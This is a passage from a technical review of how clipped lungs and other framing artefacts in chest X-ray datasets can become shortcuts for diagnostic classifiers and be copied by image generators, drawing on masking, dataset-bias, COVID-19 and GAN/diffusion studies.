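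Training pushes the classifier to predict a positive label even when the affected lung is cropped out. The usual penalty for a positive label is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, so the penalty for this image is 2.3 if the classifier predicts 10% and 0.7 if it predicts 50%. The classifier can lower the penalty only by using something in the image that distinguishes it from healthy ones, such as AP projection, a breathing tube or the clipping itself. Some cues are medically sound. For example, a large effusion can push the heart towards the other side. The others work only as long as they remain more common in images of sick patients.

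The effect reverses if the radiologists saw only the clipped images. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 one-lung images, 200 patients have an effusion on one side, equally often left and right, so the missing lung hides about 100 of the effusions. If the radiologists had other views, all 200 images would be labeled with effusion, though about half would show no fluid. If they had only the clipped images, they would label about 100, and the classifier would learn that effusion is less likely when a lung is missing. The same framing fault could therefore raise the predicted probability of effusion in one dataset and lower it in another.

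How often either happens is unknown, but image and report labels differ even without clipping. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), annotators labeled 650 images after seeing either the images or the reports. Those who saw the images marked pleural effusion as present in 122 and 114 cases, and those who saw the reports marked it in 92 and 93. Datasets that radiologists label from the images should contain far fewer labels for findings the image doesn't show. *BenchMD* (2023) describes VinDr-CXR, from two hospitals in Vietnam, as having radiologist-generated labels.

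Cropping the bottom of an image is likely to hide more labelled disease than cropping the same area from the top. In PadChest, Bustos and colleagues found that 34,661 of the 78,888 findings located in the lungs (44%) were in the lower part.

### A heart that looks too large

Clipping can also distort evidence that remains in the image. Doctors often judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the greatest horizontal width of the heart divided by the greatest horizontal width of the chest between the inner edges of the ribs. Bodritti gives a normal range of about 0.42 to 0.50, and higher values generally suggest cardiomegaly.

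A heart 14 cm wide in a chest 30 cm wide has a normal heart-to-chest width ratio of 0.47. If cropping removes 3 cm from one side of the chest, the ratio rises to 14 / 27, or 0.52, and the heart appears enlarged.

When a whole lung is missing, the measured ratio can be too high or too low, because most of the heart lies to the left of the midline. Suppose 9 cm of this heart is on the left and 5 cm on the right. An image cropped at the midline to show only the left side gives 9 / 15, or 0.60. One that shows only the right side gives 5 / 15, or 0.33, and would make even a considerably enlarged heart look small.

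Software can recover some of the lost width. Bodritti's network, which draws the lungs beyond the edge of the image, estimated the cardiothoracic ratio with an average error of 0.038 on complete images and 0.058 on clipped ones. An error of 0.058 is large compared with the difference in ratio between normal and abnormal hearts. In 25,369 PA images from CheXpert without a positive label for cardiomegaly, the average estimated ratio was 0.498, almost exactly the usual threshold of 0.5.

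A classifier can make the same mistake without calculating this ratio. If preprocessing enlarges a clipped image to the standard input size, the heart covers more pixels than it would in a complete image. The classifier may then predict cardiomegaly even if it relies on heart size and has never used clipping as a cue. In an AP image, magnification from the projection would add to the error.

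## Do classifiers use what lies outside the lungs?

Classifiers can predict several chest diagnoses well above chance even after researchers remove the lungs from the image. The rest of the image therefore contains information that predicts the labels, and clipping could be part of that information. But the experiments that show this either remove both lungs or compare whole datasets, and none measures the effect of one missing lung.

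### Classifying images without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, worked with 93,203 frontal images from PadChest and five diagnoses: cardiomegaly, pneumonia, atelectasis, effusion and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). They took lung outlines from CheXmask and prepared five versions of the dataset:

- full images
- images with everything inside the lung outlines removed
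- images with a rectangular box around both lungs removed, which also takes out most of the heart
- images showing only what lies inside the outlines
- images showing only what lies inside the box

They trained a separate set of classifiers on each version, all using the standard DenseNet-121 network, and tested them on the fifth of the images they had set aside.

All five sets did well on images masked in the same way as their training images. AUCs for effusion ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, and the lowest AUC for any diagnosis was 0.74, for pneumonia with the whole box removed. For comparison, Sourget and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray's projection. These three facts predicted the diagnoses less well than the images without the lungs did, with AUCs of 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.70 for pneumothorax, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.72 for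 effusion and 0.77 for cardiomegaly.

A classifier trained on images without lungs can only use the surroundings. Sourget and colleagues also took classifiers trained on full images, which are closer to what a hospital would use, and tested them on masked images. For every diagnosis, these classifiers did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. *Mask of truth* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, reports AUCs for effusion of 0.86 without the lungs, 0.47 with only the lungs, and 0.91 with everything inside the box.

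The 0.47 doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the lungs. The classifier had never been trained on lungs cut out of their surroundings, and may have failed because the images were so unusual. The outlines may also exclude the fluid itself, which collects around the lung. Classifiers trained on lungs-only images reached at least 0.85 for effusion, so those images do contain usable evidence, but the full-image classifier couldn't use it in that form.

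Sourget and colleagues also enlarged the masks step by step. When they removed the lungs and progressively more of their surroundings, the largest drop in AUC for most diagnoses came only after most of the image was gone. The AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until nothing was left. When they instead started with only the lungs and gradually revealed the surroundings, the AUC approached the full-image result at a dilation factor of 50, while covering their whole example image took a factor of about 300. The classifiers apparently relied heavily on a band just outside the lungs, and also on features farther away.

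A radiology resident with five years of experience read 75 of the images, three for each combination of diagnosis and masking. The lungless images contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found 2. One of these patients had an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are gone. The resident's results are only loosely comparable with the classifiers' AUCs, because an AUC measures how well a model ranks images and the resident had to commit to a diagnosis. The resident also had trouble with full images, often because the projection was not given. Still, finding only 2 of 35 cases suggests that the classifiers were using something that radiologists do not.

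### Why the result does not identify the cue

One possible explanation is that the images still showed some of the disease or some of the lung. *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks* (2024) compared standard lung outlines with lung volumes from CT scans and found that the outlines miss about 27% of the lungs, and 33% of the left lung. Much of the missing part lies behind other structures in the chest. Removing the outlined area can therefore leave a good deal of lung in the image.

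Removing the whole box avoids most of this problem. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) drew a region around the lungs and heart with a small margin, and measured how much of the radiologists' disease markings fell inside it. On average, the region contained 99.0% of the markings in CheXpert, 98.0% in VinDr-CXR and 96.3% in ChestX-ray14. A box around the lungs covers most of the same region, but not the strip just below them. Disease that is still visible after the box is removed is therefore unlikely to explain all the remaining performance.

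The mask can also reveal the diagnosis. If the software cuts along the lung outline, the hole has the shape of the lungs, and an enlarged heart or a pool of fluid changes that shape. A box hides the outline but not the height, width or position of the lungs. In a separate experiment on eye photographs, Sourget and colleagues enlarged the mask around the optic disc either only in patients with glaucoma or only in healthy people. Even the smallest enlargement was enough for one classifier to reach an AUC of 1.0.

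For the same reason, removing the lungs does not remove the evidence of clipping. In a complete image, the box has some margin on every side. If the left lung runs off the picture, the box reaches that edge, leaving no margin, which may even make the clipping easier to detect. Sourget and colleagues also padded images to a square with black where necessary, so a classifier could recover a file's original proportions and detect unusually narrow files.

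However, clipping probably contributed little to their AUCs. They excluded studies labelled "suboptimal" and images with low-scoring lung masks, which would have removed some of the clipped images. Clipping is also too rare to produce such high AUCs. In the worked example in the previous section, a classifier that used only clipping had an AUC of about 0.55. Most of the information must have come from cues present in many more images.

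Sourget and colleagues looked for those cues with SHAP, a method that hides parts of an image and measures how the prediction changes. For cardiomegaly, SHAP highlighted the heart and a pacemaker, which is common in people with heart disease but does not enlarge the heart. In images without lungs, it highlighted areas at the edge of the image for no visible reason. Framing could explain this, but so could image noise or a difference in processing. SHAP explains one image at a time, so it can miss a cue spread evenly over the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

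A test on another hospital's images might have helped, since many shortcuts work only in the dataset where they arose. Sourget and colleagues applied all their classifiers to 22,004 full images from ChestX-ray14.

| Training images (PadChest) | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Lungs removed | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
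| Lung box removed | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Only lungs | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Only lung box | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The classifiers trained without lungs and those trained only on lungs did about equally badly. Those trained without lungs would be expected to do poorly if they had learned cues specific to PadChest, but both groups were trained on masked images and tested on complete ones, so the image type changed along with the hospital. The full-image classifiers had no such mismatch, and their AUCs were also low. They may have depended on PadChest's shortcuts, but differences in patients or labels between the two hospitals could also have lowered their scores.

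### Naming the dataset

Another way to look for information unrelated to disease is to train a network to identify which dataset an image came from. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, did this with frontal images from the four large datasets. They sampled 100,000 images from each, saved them all in the same format and size, and put all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

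They repeated the task with four kinds of image. The "cropped" images showed only a tight box around the lungs, with black patches over the top corners to hide text markers. The "organ maps" showed 14 anatomical structures as flat regions drawn by software in place of the X-ray, and the "outlines" showed only the borders of those regions, one pixel thick. The "heart-and-lung" images kept the original pixels of the heart, lungs and nearby large vessels, with everything else black.

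The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a dataset's images that the network identified with the share of images it attributed to that dataset that did come from it. The three networks range from AlexNet, an early image classifier, to a vision transformer, a newer design.

| Image type | ResNet50 | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped | 99.3% | 97.8% | 95.4% |
| Heart and lungs | 99.0% | 95.5% | 91.6% |
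| Outlines | 88.6% | 86.3% | 61.3% |
| Organ maps | 86.6% | 85.5% | 68.4% |

Dack and Dai attribute the high scores mainly to brightness and texture, which depend on the X-ray machine and on how each hospital and dataset processed its files. Their best evidence is that ResNet50 still scored 97.8% after they cut the cropped images into patches and shuffled the patches. Shuffling destroys most of the information about where the lungs lie in the frame, so framing cannot be necessary for a high score. When they shuffled every pixel, leaving only the overall mix of light and dark, the score fell to 62.5%, still far above chance.

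However, ResNet50 scored 88.6% on the outlines, which contain no brightness or texture. That is hard to reconcile with Dack and Dai's claim that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant to the bias. Structure alone seems to be enough to identify most images. Brightness and texture also seem to be enough, and to be the stronger source of information.

The outlines probably reveal, in part, how tightly the images are framed. In PadChest, each lung took up 16% to 17% of the image on average, compared with 12% to 14% in the other three datasets, and the background took up 30%, compared with 40% in CheXpert. PadChest was the easiest dataset to recognise from outlines, with a score of 93.9%. Its images appear to be framed more tightly, but that may not reflect practice at the Spanish hospital, because Dack and Dai used a copy that another project had converted to smaller files and may have cropped.

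But outlines also reflect body size, depth of breath and projection. If the resizing squeezed rectangular images into squares, it also changed the organs' shapes by different amounts in different datasets. The segmentation software may also outline the same lung slightly differently depending on how a hospital processes its images.

The texture explanation is also incomplete. Dack and Dai shrank the cropped images to 32 × 32 pixels, too small to preserve fine grain, and the score was still 93.7%. They suggest that the patterns survive shrinking in a reduced form. Coarser differences, such as how dark the lungs look compared with the heart, could also explain the score.

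None of this evidence isolates the effect of clipped lungs. Cropping to the lung box removes the margins but doesn't restore parts of a lung missing from the original image. In CheXpert, the left lung covered 12.2% of the image and the right 13.5%, while in ChestX-ray14 the left was slightly larger than the right. Frequent clipping of the left lung in CheXpert would produce this difference between the datasets, but so would larger hearts or more left lungs turned white by disease.

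Recognising a dataset also becomes a shortcut only if the datasets differ in their mix of diagnoses.

### The COVID-19 classifiers of 2020

Researchers trained many early COVID-19 classifiers on positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their Dataset I combined COVID-19 images from the online collection described earlier, most of them cropped from scientific publications, with images without COVID-19 from ChestX-ray14. For Dataset II they chose sources that seemed better matched, taking the negative images from PadChest and the positive ones from a COVID-19 collection from the same region of Spain.

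Joseph Janizek, one of the lead researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such a complete split between sources was "worst-case confounding".

DeGrave and colleagues report that classifiers trained on Dataset I had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources but only 0.76 on Dataset II. Since chance is 0.5, they lost about half of their advantage over chance. Classifiers trained on Dataset II fell from 0.995 on new images from the same sources to 0.70 on Dataset I, so drawing both of Dataset II's groups from one region had not solved the problem.

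Projection may explain part of the second drop. Among the Spanish images, 58% of those with COVID-19 were AP, compared with about 5% of those from PadChest. The difference was reversed in Dataset I, where 26% of the images in the collection from publications were AP, compared with 40% of those from ChestX-ray14. A classifier that learned from the Spanish images to treat AP projection as a sign of COVID-19 would tend to make errors on Dataset I.

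DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether the labels could explain the drop. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive might have had normal-looking lungs. When they counted as positive only the images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the drop remained.

DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on a prediction, to find out what the classifiers were using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, the edges and bottom corners of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The researchers attribute the highlighting of the edges, diaphragm and heart to differences in positioning and projection between the sources.

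DeGrave and colleagues then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network alters images and another tries to tell the results from real ones. It learned to make negative images look like positive ones and vice versa. The GAN made the lungs whiter or darker, which is a real sign of disease, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. A classifier need not use every difference the GAN finds, but when they gave the altered images to their classifiers, the predictions reliably changed to match.

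DeGrave and colleagues ran two further experiments that changed one feature at a time. In the first, swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image raised the negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The second tested the position of the shoulders, which tended to sit at the top edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. Copying the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners raised the predicted probability from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. Random patches of the same size in the same corners almost never had as large an effect.

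The shoulder experiment is the closest thing here to a direct test of framing, and it shows that a classifier can respond to the body's position in the picture. But the image would still have counted as negative at any ordinary threshold, and the lungs stayed in the frame. The training data was also an extreme case, because any consistent difference in framing between the sources would almost perfectly predict the diagnosis. Clipping in a single hospital's archive would be a much weaker predictor.

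DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results at a second hospital do not rule out shortcuts. They trained networks to recognise projection and the patient's sex, with AUCs of about 0.95 or higher even on the other dataset. A shortcut will keep working at another hospital if the cue is just as easy to detect there and goes with the same diagnosis. If bedside X-rays clip the lungs more often than other X-rays at most hospitals, clipping could be such a shortcut.

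Later COVID-19 studies found a similar mix of real and spurious cues. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, saliency maps consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations.

### Has anyone removed just one lung?

The experiments above make it plausible that classifiers use a missing lung as a cue, since they show classifiers using what surrounds the lungs and, in one case, the position of the shoulders. A brief search found no experiment that tests this directly by cropping one lung out of otherwise complete chest X-rays and measuring how a classifier's predictions change.

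Such an experiment would be easy to run but harder to interpret, because cropping can remove evidence of disease as well as add a cue. Studies that mask the area outside the lungs already have this problem. In *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020), the best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 on full images to 0.83 after segmentation. Some of the drop probably came from losing a shortcut, because heatmaps showed the model using text printed on the images, and portable machines often add the words "AP Portable". But segmentation may also have removed diseased parts of the lungs. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) got its best average AUC, 0.794, from unmasked images, and a loose mask around the lungs reduced performance less than a tight one. The wider margin could have restored diagnostic information,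 shortcuts or both.

Cropping out one lung would most obviously lower a patient's score when the disease is in that lung. If the only effusion is in the left lung and the crop removes that lung, the classifier is right to predict a lower probability.

A higher score for a healthy patient is more suspicious, but it doesn't prove the classifier has learned a shortcut either. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have an effusion on one side, half of them on the left, and the classifier can recognise every effusion in the picture. With complete images, it gives healthy patients a probability close to zero. If every left lung is cropped out, the right side looks clear in 900 patients, the 800 healthy ones and the 100 whose effusion is on the left. The correct probability for each of them is 100 / 900, or 11%. A classifier could therefore raise a healthy patient's score from near zero to 11% without using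 a shortcut, because the cropped image can't rule out an effusion on the left.

If the probability rose to 40%, missing evidence alone would not explain it. The classifier might have learned that clipped images tend to come from sick patients, or it might be reacting to an unnaturally sharp edge or to a heart that looks larger because the cropped image was enlarged. Telling these explanations apart requires further controls, such as cropping the same area from the margins.

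The two effects can also cancel. In a patient with a left effusion, cropping out the left lung removes the fluid and lowers the score, while the clipping itself may raise it. The score might barely change, even though the classifier had switched from using the fluid, which is evidence of disease, to using the clipping as a shortcut.

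## Do image generators reproduce cropping?

At least one generator trained on ChestX-ray14 produces cropped X-rays, though nobody seems to have counted how often. This is unsurprising, because GANs and diffusion models learn by matching their training images, which favors copying the framing whether or not it correlates with disease. A classifier benefits from framing only if it helps predict a diagnosis.

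### Why training favours copying

In a GAN that makes new images, the generator network starts from random numbers, and the discriminator network estimates the probability that an image is real. Segal, Rubin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Clinical Realism of Synthetic Chest X-Rays*, give the standard objective:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, G(z) is the image the generator makes from the random numbers z, D is the discriminator's estimate, and E means the average over many images. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

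A generator that had learned everything about a dataset except clipping would produce no clipped images, even if 6% of the real images were clipped. The best possible discriminator would give every clipped image a probability of 1 of being real, because only real images are clipped, and every complete image a probability of 94 / (94 + 100), or 0.485. If the generator then happened to produce a clipped image, the discriminator would rate it as certainly real, and training would adjust the generator to produce more of them. Training would stop favoring clipped images once clipping was equally common in both sets.

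The pressure is weak, however, because the absence of clipped images could raise even the best discriminator's accuracy only from 50% to 53%. GANs are also prone to mode dropping, in which the generator leaves out rarer kinds of image. A GAN may therefore learn to clip, but less often than the hospital did.

A diffusion model learns by removing noise. Training adds random noise to an image, and the network predicts what was added. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022), in *RoentGen*, adapted the general-purpose image generator Stable Diffusion to chest X-rays, using this loss:

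L = 1/(h × w) × Σ (predicted noise − true noise)²

The sum gives equal weight to each of the h × w positions in a compressed version of the image, whether the position shows lung, heart or black margin. If a training image ends halfway through the left lung, a network that predicts noise as if the whole lung were in the frame will be wrong near that edge, and training will correct the error.

RoentGen also receives a text prompt, taken from the radiologist's report. Reports rarely describe framing, so the prompt gives the model little direct information about when to clip the lungs. The loss is lowest if the model clips them about as often as they are clipped in training images with similar reports, so it could learn to associate clipping with a diagnosis.

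### How FID scores a copied fault

Researchers usually judge a generator by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. They pass both sets through Inception, a network trained on everyday photographs, and record its internal features for each image. They then compare the averages (μ) and covariances (Σ) of the features in the real (r) and generated (g) sets:

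FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and identical sets score 0. Segal and colleagues note that a model that reproduces its training samples perfectly gets an ideal result, so a model could get that result while copying every clipped lung.

A simplified case with a single feature shows the incentive. Let the feature be 1 for a clipped image and 0 for a complete one, and let 6% of the real images be clipped. FID is then the squared difference between the real and generated images' averages plus the squared difference between their standard deviations.

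| Share of generated images that are clipped | FID from this feature |
|---|---|
| 6% | 0 |
| 12% | 0.011 |
| 0% | 0.060 |

A generator that never crops a lung gets the worst score of the three. One that crops lungs twice as often as the hospital did scores much better because it reproduces some of the variation in cropping.

The real Inception network may have no feature that responds so cleanly to clipping. Chambon and colleagues doubted that it captures what matters in an X-ray, so they also calculated FID with a chest X-ray classifier and with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. With 60,000 training steps instead of 1,000, RoentGen's FID improved from 6.0 to 3.6 with the chest classifier but worsened from 2.1 to 2.6 with CLIP. Changing the network still leaves an incentive to reproduce clipping if the new network's features respond to framing at all, because FID then worsens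 when the generated images include no clipped ones.

The usual measure of diversity has a similar flaw. Chambon and colleagues generated four images from each prompt and calculated their structural similarity, treating lower similarity as greater diversity. They warn that frequent errors can make a model look diverse. If one of the four images is missing part of a lung, the set will probably look more diverse.

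Asking radiologists to spot fakes would not solve the problem, because they see clipped lungs in real X-rays too, so a clipped lung is a poor clue that an image is fake. Radiologists can still catch flaws that standard metrics miss. Wong, Tliba and colleagues (2026) point out in *GazeVaLM* that an image can score well on those metrics and still contain flaws that an experienced radiologist would recognise at once. In their study, 16 radiologists distinguished real X-rays from those generated by RoentGen with 80% accuracy.

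### A GAN trained on ChestX-ray14

Of the studies covered here, only the one by Segal and colleagues provides direct evidence of cropping in generated images. They trained a progressively growing GAN on ChestX-ray14 without diagnosis labels. The GAN started with images of 4 × 4 pixels and doubled the resolution each time training settled, up to 1024 × 1024. Training took six days on four graphics processors.

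The researchers report that the source images included white borders, poor exposure, cropping and rotation, and that the GAN reproduced these flaws in "some samples". The files in ChestX-ray14 are already 1024 × 1024 pixels, so the researchers did not need to crop them for training. The GAN most likely learned the cropping from the dataset.

Segal and colleagues do not say how many samples were cropped, which edges were affected or whether any image showed only one lung. They do not define cropping, so the word may include tight framing that leaves the lungs whole. They generated 100,000 images to calculate FID and 130,000 to estimate how common each diagnosis was, but did not measure framing in either set. They released the model and a collection of its images, so others could count the cropped images and compare the percentage with McBeth and Huo's 6.1% for the real dataset.

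The GAN also reproduced the writing found on X-rays. Most of its images had a mark for the patient's left side, usually on the correct side, and many had the words "PORTABLE" or "AP". A white arrow, which shows that a patient was upright for a portable X-ray, tended to appear with text identifying the image as portable. The GAN had therefore learned some of the connections between markings as well as their shapes. It also made mistakes, such as repeating a label several times or adding text that did not match the image.

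The FID between the real and generated images was 8.02, about the same as the 7.87 between men's and women's X-rays. When Segal and colleagues split the real dataset into two similar groups with no patients in common, the FID between them was 0.53. Between images labelled edema and those with no finding, it was 59.40. The FID cannot show whether the GAN clipped lungs too often or too rarely.

Eight radiologists and trainees also judged whether images were real. They rated 61% of the generated images and 73% of the real ones as real. Abnormal bones, such as wavy ribs, were the main sign that an image was generated. The test images were only 260 × 260 pixels, which would have hidden many small faults but not a missing lung.

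### Large patterns and small objects

Jewellery, heart-monitor leads, pacemakers and intravenous catheters were largely missing from the GAN's images, or appeared half-formed where real ones would be. Segal and colleagues suggest two explanations. Small objects become visible only at the highest resolutions, which come last in training and use smaller batches of images. The network may also use much of its capacity to preserve variation between images, leaving less for fine detail.

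They found some support for the first explanation. They made their images with a running average of the generator's weights from training. The final weights, without averaging, produced more half-formed devices, as if the generator were slowly learning them. But training beyond the recommended length did not improve the devices.

A missing lung has neither disadvantage. At 4 × 4 pixels, each pixel covers a square 256 pixels wide in the full image, and losing a lung changes most of one side of the picture, so the GAN can learn this layout from the first stage onwards. By contrast, if the full image is 40 cm wide, a centimetre of missing lung base is about 26 pixels high. That is a tenth of the height of one of those squares, so it would become visible only after the resolution has doubled several times. One-lung images should therefore be the easiest clipped images for a GAN to represent,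 although they are probably also the rarest.

Diffusion models should also favour large patterns. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512 × 512 pixel image to a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 positions. A full-height strip one-tenth of the image's width covers about 410 of them, while a pacemaker lead 8 pixels wide and 256 long covers about 32. Each position has the same weight in the loss, so an error across the strip can add far more to the loss than an error across the lead.

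Noise also hides small objects more than large regions. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes ChexGen, a diffusion model that learns from images at 1,000 levels of noise. By its published formula, the image at level 500 keeps only 28% of its original strength, while the noise is at 96% of its full strength. A network can still distinguish a dark half from a bright half at that level, because noise averages out over a large area, but a thin wire is lost. Generators other than GANs also have difficulty with small objects. *Vision-Language Generative Model for View-Specific Chest X-ray Generation* (2023) presents a generator of frontal and lateral views, and reports that medical devices in the generated images differ slightly in position and shape from those in the originals.

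The GAN copied side markers well even though they are small, so size can't be the whole explanation. Markers appear on most images, in a few standard forms and in similar places, whereas catheters and leads take a different path in every patient. Clipping is large but uncommon, and the edge affected and the amount removed vary. Generators will probably learn to produce it, but they may not reproduce its frequency accurately.

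### Cut-off heads in ordinary pictures

The clearest precedent comes from outside medicine. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor to Stable Diffusion and shows that earlier versions often cut off their subjects. When asked for a cat dressed as Napoleon, for example, versions 1.5 and 2.1 produced cats with part of the head outside the picture.

Podell and colleagues attribute this to how developers prepare training images. Images in a batch must be the same size, so a typical program shrinks each one until its shorter side fits, then crops the longer side at a random position. A photograph of 1536 × 1024 pixels becomes 768 × 512, and a square crop keeps only two-thirds of it. Many subjects end up off-centre, and the model learns to generate them that way.

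To fix this, they kept the random crops but gave the model the number of pixels cut from the top and from the left of each training image as extra inputs. A user can then set both numbers to zero, which usually produces a centred subject, or enter larger numbers to get a picture that looks cropped.

The evidence consists of example pictures. Podell and colleagues did not count cut-off subjects, and their numerical test covered a different input, the original size of the image. SDXL also differs from earlier versions in other ways, such as having a network three times as large, so comparing the versions does not prove that random crops caused the problem. Changing only the crop coordinates within one model changes the framing, which is better evidence. SDXL had clearly learned what cropping looks like and could produce it separately from the subject.

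This matters for chest X-rays partly because some medical generators are built on the same models. RoentGen started from Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes its successor, RoentGen-v2, which started from version 2.1, one of the two versions that Podell and colleagues show cutting off heads. Both generators may have started with a tendency to crop, although retraining on X-rays could have replaced it with the way the hospital's images are framed.

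### Generated X-rays that show too much

A generator can also show too much of the body instead of cutting off part of the lungs. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, to make 300 frontal chest X-rays, half with pneumonia and half healthy. Most extended beyond the chest, and all had a digital watermark. Peng and colleagues cropped the bottom 30% of every image, which removed both the watermark and the excess anatomy.

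They then trained one classifier to recognise pneumonia from the untrimmed images and another from the trimmed ones. For comparison, they trained a third on the same number of real CheXpert images. They tested all three on two collections of real X-rays. The table gives the AUCs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Training images | Chest X-Ray dataset (5,856 images) | RSNA dataset (14,863 images) |
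|---|---|---|
| Generated, untrimmed | 0.643 (0.588–0.697) | 0.865 (0.839–0.891) |
| Generated, trimmed | 0.792 (0.747–0.837) | 0.877 (0.843–0.910) |
| Real | 0.845 (0.812–0.877) | 0.908 (0.891–0.925) |

Trimming helped a great deal on the first collection. On the second, the gain was only 0.012 and the intervals overlap almost entirely, so the gain may be due to chance. The first collection includes children, while all the generated images represented adults, which may have made the classifier more sensitive to differences in scale.

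Because one crop removed both the extra body and the watermark, the experiment cannot show which of them caused the harm. The wide view seems the more likely cause. The watermark was on both healthy and diseased images, so it could not help a classifier tell them apart. A wide view makes the lungs smaller once the program shrinks every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the classifier has to recognise disease at a different scale in real images. A third set of training images, with the watermark removed and the wide view kept, would have tested this.

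These results show that a generator's framing can affect a classifier trained on its output. However, they concern excess anatomy rather than missing lungs, and they do not show that a generator copies the framing of a hospital dataset. The remedy, a fixed 30% crop, would cut through the lung bases of any generated X-ray that was already framed normally.

### Do developers filter out clipped images?

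The filters that developers describe are mostly based on report text, diagnosis and projection. Chambon and colleagues removed Boston images whose report summaries were very short or too long for the model, and limited the number of normal cases. Their main training set contained 38,009 images, all PA. If PA images are clipped less often than bedside ones, using only PA images would have reduced clipping as a side effect. But if 6.6% of the set were too narrow, the rate von Berg and colleagues found for PA images, about 2,500 such images would remain.

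ChexGen's training set is much larger, with 959,206 images from eight public collections, including all four large datasets. Most images came with labels instead of full reports, so Ji and colleagues used one language model to turn the labels into descriptions and another to check the descriptions against the labels. These checks improve the text, but an image showing only one lung would still pass if its diagnosis was accurate. For the last stage of training, they chose 45,000 PA images from Boston, again selecting by projection and report.

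The tests of the finished models also don't check for clipping. Ji and colleagues report an FID of 0.57 for ChexGen and 6.80 for RoentGen, using features from a chest X-ray classifier. The lower score means that ChexGen's images match real X-rays more closely, which could include matching their clipping. The RoentGen-v2 team chose among versions of its model partly by checking whether classifiers could recognise the requested disease, sex and race in the images, and a clipped image could pass all three checks.

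Some researchers examine individual images. Before the study with 16 radiologists, Wong and colleagues had another radiologist remove RoentGen images with serious faults, such as distorted anatomy or stray text. They do not mention clipping. In *CRAFT*, Chung, El Darzi and colleagues (2026) argue that FID describes a whole set of images and cannot show whether a single image meets clinical criteria. They instead compare each image with a written checklist for its diagnosis. The checklist for a normal chest X-ray includes sharp costophrenic angles, which an image clipped at the bottom cannot show. However, the score measures overall similarity between image and text, so one missing angle might barely change it.

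Unmeasured clipping could spread further when developers train new models on generated images. *Spot the fake lungs* (2022), a study of diffusion models for X-rays and CT scans, warns that synthetic data carry over the biases of the original data, and that later models may amplify them. The RoentGen-v2 project generated 565,154 synthetic studies for training classifiers. If 6.1% of these were clipped, as in ChestX-ray14, about 34,000 would have incomplete lungs.

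## Do generators treat cropping as a feature and tie it to disease?

A brief search found no published report of a chest X-ray generator with a feature for clipping, and no study comparing how often a generator clips the lungs for different diagnoses. The only direct evidence it found is from Segal and colleagues, who reported cropping in some of their GAN's images. There is better evidence for other incidental properties, mainly chest drains and projection, which gives some idea of what to expect for clipping.

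### Three claims and how to test them

People who say that a generator has "learned cropping" may mean any of three things:

- The generator sometimes produces clipped images.
- It represents clipping internally, in a form that researchers can read or change.
- It clips the lungs more often when the prompt names a disease.

Researchers can settle the first claim by counting clipped images, as long as they define clipping the same way for the generated images and the training set. With 1,000 images and a true rate of 6%, the measured rate would usually fall between 4.5% and 7.5%.

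Testing whether a generator represents clipping internally is harder. A GAN's starting numbers fully determine each image, including whether the lungs are clipped, so researchers need to test whether they do so in a simple way. One test is a probe, a small classifier that predicts clipping from the model's internal activity. But a probe may pick up information that the generator never uses. A stronger test is to move the internal code step by step in one direction and generate an image at each step. If one lung slides out of the frame while the heart, ribs and devices stay the same, the model has a clipping feature that researchers can control.

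To test whether a generator ties clipping to disease, researchers compare how often it clips images generated from disease prompts and from healthy prompts. In the earlier worked example, 13.8% of diseased images and 3.8% of healthy ones were clipped. About 125 images per prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. But a generator that had learned this dataset perfectly would show the same gap. To show that a generator exaggerates the link, researchers would also need the clipping rate for each diagnosis in the training data.

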